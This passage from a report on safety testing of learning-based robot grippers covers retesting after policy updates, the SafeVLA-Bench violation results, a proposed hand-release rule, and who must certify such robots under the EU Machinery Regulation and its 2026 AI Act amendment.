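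The integrator can avoid much of this by testing the policy and the safety equipment separately. A pressure regulator that caps the grip at 15 N works the same way whichever policy is running. So does a release that runs on the gripper's own controller, if the policy cannot override it. Tests of these parts remain valid after a policy update if the tester has tried the worst commands a policy could send. The tester only has to repeat the trials that depend on the policy, such as those that measure how often it recognizes a hand. At one minute per trial, 300 trials take five hours, which is feasible for a monthly update but not for a robot that learns continuously.

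Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a poor policy will pass by chance. A policy with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a company tests ten versions with that failure rate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The company should therefore keep the results of the versions that failed, and use new set-ups for each version so that engineers do not tune the policy to the test.

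Test reports also need to identify the exact software tested. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of changes to its software. It also requires a log of safety software versions uploaded after the sale, which must cover five years from each upload. An assessor can use these records to check whether the robot in the factory still runs the version that passed.

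### Benchmarks for success and safety

Researchers have begun to score learned policies on safety as well as success, but mostly for damage to objects. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, evaluated 24 policies on LIBERO and on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. They left the tasks unchanged and checked the recorded movements for eight kinds of violation:

- too much force between the arm and the furniture
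- too much force between the held object and the furniture
- too much force in any other recorded contact
- moving an object that is not part of the task
- tilting a held object too far
- letting a held object slip
- too much torque in a joint
- the arm hitting itself

They applied a check only where it made sense. For example, a robot may tilt a bottle when the task is to put it in a wine rack.

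Policies with high success rates still committed many violations. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO episodes, yet each broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of episodes. In RoboCasa-365, between 38% and 56% of successful episodes included a violation, depending on the policy. Policies that succeeded more often were not always safer. GR00T-N1.7's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than OpenVLA-7B's, but it complied with the rules in only 72.0% of episodes, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B.

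Fan and colleagues also measured how serious each violation was. For a contact with a limit of 200 N, they set 400 N as the severe level and calculated

severity = (force − 200) / (400 − 200), up to a maximum of 1

A force of 201 N scores 0.005, and one of 500 N scores 1. These scores are more informative than a pass or fail, and an assessor could score late releases in a similar way.

These results are good evidence that a success rate alone is a poor measure of safety. They do not show that a robot is safe around hands, because the simulated scenes contain no people. The 200 N limit is a stand-in based on ISO/TS 15066 and exceeds the 140 N clamping limit for a hand. Most LIBERO results come from 20 episodes of each of ten tasks, so the doubts about independence apply here too.

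None of the benchmark's eight checks tests whether a robot lets go when it should. One counts a downward slip of 2 centimetres during a grasp as a violation. That is sensible for a cup, but a policy trained only on such scores may learn to hold on more firmly. In one experiment, training on the benchmark's safety labels raised a policy's compliance from 85.0% to 90.8%.

Fan and colleagues describe several other benchmarks from 2026. OopsieVerse converts impacts, heat and spilled liquids into damage on a scale from 0 to 100, and counts a task as safely completed only if every object keeps a health score above 95. SafeManip checks whether events in RoboCasa tasks follow rules about order and timing, and LIBERO-Safety includes safety in its definition of success. HazardArena covers hazards that depend on the meaning of a scene, and SoftVTBench covers soft objects. Their descriptions do not include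 any measurement of how long a gripper stays closed on a person.

A release rule would fit easily into SafeVLA-Bench's method, which uses signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about how measurements change over time. The rule could be:

whenever a hand is between the jaws and the force exceeds 5 N, the force must fall below 1 N within 0.5 seconds and stay there until the hand is out

The harder part would be simulating a hand that realistically deforms, blocks the camera and pulls back. Until somebody does this, designers can use benchmark scores to choose between policies, but they still need to test release on the actual gripper.

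### Who has to assess the finished robot

Under European law, the manufacturer of a robot arm cannot certify the arm's release for every use. DGUV says that an arm alone is partly completed machinery and comes with a declaration of incorporation. The complete system, including the gripper, workpieces and other equipment, needs its own declaration of conformity and CE mark. The integrator normally provides these and must put its own name on the system, because the arm maker's type plate is not enough.

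DGUV's 2017 guide describes the rules under the 2006 Machinery Directive, which applies until the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. Under the Regulation, a company that builds a machine for its own use also counts as its manufacturer. A factory that buys an arm and a gripper and assembles them itself must therefore carry out the risk assessment, prepare the technical documentation and keep it for at least ten years. Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, because the law requires an outside body only for certain listed categories.

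Anyone who later makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine. A physical or digital change counts only if the original manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Fitting a much stronger gripper could easily qualify. Retraining a policy so that it grasps closer to people's fingers might increase the risk without meeting the last condition. The employer would still need to reassess the workplace, even if the law did not treat the employer as a new manufacturer.

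The Regulation exempts machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, which probably covers some of the prototypes described earlier. It also exempts household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A humanoid that does the laundry may or may not count as a household appliance, so its manufacturer should settle that question before choosing which rules to follow.

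The duty to check a robot continues after installation. Germany's Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health requires regular inspections, and DGUV recommends at least a visual check and a function test every year. DGUV also calls for checks on contact forces after repairs, accidents, changes of parts, or wear in the joints and brakes. For some robots, an internal system test or a reference measurement is enough. A worn spring or a sticky screw can slow a release without increasing the peak force, so a short release test would fit well into the yearly inspection.

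### Safety functions that use machine learning

The Regulation has stricter rules for some uses of machine learning. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, third-party assessment is compulsory for six categories. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machines with such systems built in, but in that case the third party assesses only those systems.

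A learned policy that only picks up parts would not fall into these categories if independent equipment limits its force and releases trapped hands. A network that the designer relies on to recognize a hand and open the jaws does ensure a safety function. It is less clear whether that network is "self-evolving" if its training ended before the sale, because the Regulation does not define the term. The rules on risk assessment refer to hazards that may arise from an "intended evolution" of behaviour during the machine's life, which suggests that a fixed network might not count. But a manufacturer would take a legal risk by relying on this reading, and should ask an assessment body first.

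A robot that keeps learning while it works faces further restrictions. It may not change its own settings or rules during a learning phase if the change could be hazardous, so it must not be able to raise its own limit on grip force. Its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space. Where software ensures a safety function, the system must record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. These records could help investigators learn why a gripper stayed closed.

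An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 changed how these rules relate to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence (official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that their high-risk systems comply. The amendment did not postpone the Machinery Regulation itself. The Regulation will also apply in Northern Ireland, where the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact*, published in August 2026, confirms the January 2027 date.

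A UK government memorandum gives two conditions for a machine to count as high-risk. Its AI must serve as a safety component, which includes AI whose failure could endanger people, and the machine must belong to a listed category that can require outside assessment. The government currently expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions. An ordinary robot arm is not in a listed category, so it would probably not be high-risk merely because a VLA controls it. A learned hand detector sold separately might be high-risk, because the list includes protective devices that detect people. It could be high-risk even if its network stays fixed and the manufacturer is allowed to assess it without outside help by following the relevant standards.

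Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue that the change leaves workers' protection uncertain until 2028. They describe a forklift that does not brake because its AI fails to recognize a person, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They also object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk organization EUROGIP, is less critical. It says that the aim is to reorganize the obligations and that the existing safety requirements still apply in full, though the outcome will depend on what the Commission adds.

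"Limbo" is too strong a word for the mechanical hazards of a gripper, because the rules on stopping, power failure and falling loads do not depend on the new AI requirements. The criticism about records is more convincing, because the one-year recording rule applies to machines with self-evolving behaviour, and a manufacturer might argue that it does not cover a fixed network. Integrators can avoid this problem by recording the policy's commands, the jaw force and the jaw position whenever the gripper releases or fails to release, whether or not the law requires it.
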